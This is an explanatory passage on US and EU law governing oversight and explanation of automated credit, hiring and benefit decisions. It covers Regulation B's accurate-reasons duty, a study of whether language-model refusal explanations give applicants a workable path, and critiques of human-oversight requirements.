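### Oversight in the United States

No general federal law in the United States requires a person to decide on a loan or a job application. Bank regulators instead expect banks to control the risks of their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who are independent of a model's developers and influential enough to get it changed. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a revised version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The new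 guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit model but not a language model that writes about the result. The exclusion doesn't relax any statutory duty, including the duty to give accurate reasons.

Colorado came closest to a general rule. Its 2024 law would have required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, and to offer appeals with human review where feasible. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, firms must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable result. People can also correct wrong data and ask for human review.

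Job applicants are also suing under much older discrimination laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let *Mobley v. Workday* proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software recommends some candidates and rejects others. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and the case had not gone to trial by spring 2026. If the theory succeeds, a vendor could share liability for its recommendations, but employers would remain responsible for their own decisions.

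### When a fluent reason breaks the rule

American law is much stricter about reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't simply cite its internal policy or a low score. A business with annual revenue of up to $1 million has much the same rights as a consumer, and a larger one can ask for written reasons within 60 days.

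The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Under the official commentary, a lender may not leave out a principal reason just because an applicant would find it puzzling. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

Regulation B therefore requires very nearly a faithful explanation, and the three paragraphs explaining why the bank refused the manufacturer might not qualify. In the bank's hypothetical test, the hour of submission affected some refusals, but no explanation mentioned it. If the hour was a principal reason for refusing the manufacturer, a notice that cites the manufacturer's large customer is inaccurate, even if it sounds sensible.

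The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn dozens of guidance documents, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not follow it, but it might be enough to describe how different personal data would have changed the result.

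*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for legal purposes. It proposes a broader reading of "explanation", which it calls "justifiable AI". A justification may help someone argue that a refusal was unfair. But it doesn't meet Regulation B's accuracy requirement if it gives a reason the lender could have had rather than one that affected the score. A lender that uses a language model only to put computed reasons into words should still compare the finished notice with those reasons.

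### A true reason that does not help

Even an accurate notice may not tell applicants what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for US public housing that has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, gave the family's excess assets as the reason and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be ineligible because of the home.

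Arunkumar calls an explanation valid for recourse if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the applicant is asking for, could turn the refusal into an approval. Let R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ be the separate reasons for a refusal, each a set of changeable facts that is enough to cause the refusal. Let C be the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites. The explanation is valid exactly when

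C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

The explanation must include at least one fact from every reason. The family's assets and its home are separate reasons, so the explanation must include both. If one fact were part of every reason, that fact alone would be enough.

The study tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, three for US public benefits and four for access to computer systems. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had several reasons, correctly stating only one of them almost never gave the applicant a way forward. Of the explanations of such refusals that included at least one complete, correct reason, 37% still failed the test.

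The five commercial models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave valid explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, compared with 23% to 70% for the small open models. The commercial models' average fell to 84% for refusals with four or more reasons.

These figures come from a lenient test. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if the applicant has to guess which change. Arunkumar also had 13 models write directly to the applicant, and then applied the proposed changes exactly as written. Depending on the model, 8% to 56% of the explanations contained advice that led to approval.

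GPT-6 Luna was much better at telling valid explanations from invalid ones when it rated whether acting on the explanation would work (a score of 0.97) than when it rated whether the reasons were correct (0.62). On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A bank that uses a second AI to check its refusal letters should therefore ask it whether acting on the stated reasons would work, as well as whether they are true.

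The most reliable remedy was to compute every reason from the rules and give the list to the language model. Three small models that received this list produced valid explanations 95% of the time on average. Simply asking for every reason also raised the rate, by 14 to 61 percentage points for the open models that had started below 90%.

The test cases were artificial and gave every combination of facts equal weight, so the percentages don't describe real applicants. Many credit models add factors together instead of setting a separate threshold for each, so one large improvement may be enough. But the bank's invented test had a similar pattern, with 130 of 200 refusals remaining after the customer problem disappeared.

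Regulation B doesn't prevent this. It requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but not to tell the applicant how to get approved. Under the commentary, the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Arunkumar points out that a notice can follow this advice and still leave the applicant with no change that would work. A lender could go further than the rule and tell applicants whether the cited problems are the only obstacles. Sometimes it would have to say that nothing they can change would help, which was true of 45% to 86% of the refusals with several reasons under the three benefit programmes.

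### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Worse, the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer critics of a doubtful system by pointing to the official who can overrule it. When the system causes harm, that official takes the blame, while the vendor and the managers who chose the system avoid scrutiny.

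Green wrote about governments, but a bank can use a credit manager's signature in the same way. Evidence that review gets worse when errors are rare supports the claim that people often can't provide the required oversight. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, makes the related complaint that nobody specifies how to carry out human oversight under the AI Act or who should do it. The claim about legitimacy is plausible but harder to prove, because nobody can observe which systems firms would have abandoned if they had no reviewer to point to.

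One reply is that a law can require evidence that oversight works, not just a person's involvement. Green's own proposal is a strong version of this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. Green and defenders of oversight rules therefore disagree less about the remedy than about whether existing laws provide it.

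Article 14 of the AI Act offers some support for the reply because it requires oversight to be effective. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this requirement obliges providers to design for oversight in advance if people can't oversee AI agents effectively just by reacting to the agents' actions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a log may satisfy the duty to keep records without showing that effective oversight was possible. A list of the manager's approvals, for example, doesn't show whether the manager had the information needed to refuse.

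A bank would have better evidence of review than a signature if it planted errors in files and measured how many its managers caught and how many sound files they wrongly turned down. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum detection rate or requires a firm to measure one. Providers of hiring and credit systems will also assess their own compliance, without an outside body, and a firm that designs its own test can plant errors that are easy to find. Green's criticism therefore still applies strongly to any rule that a firm can satisfy with a job description and a log. It would be much weaker if an outside examiner planted the errors and could suspend a system whose reviewers missed them.
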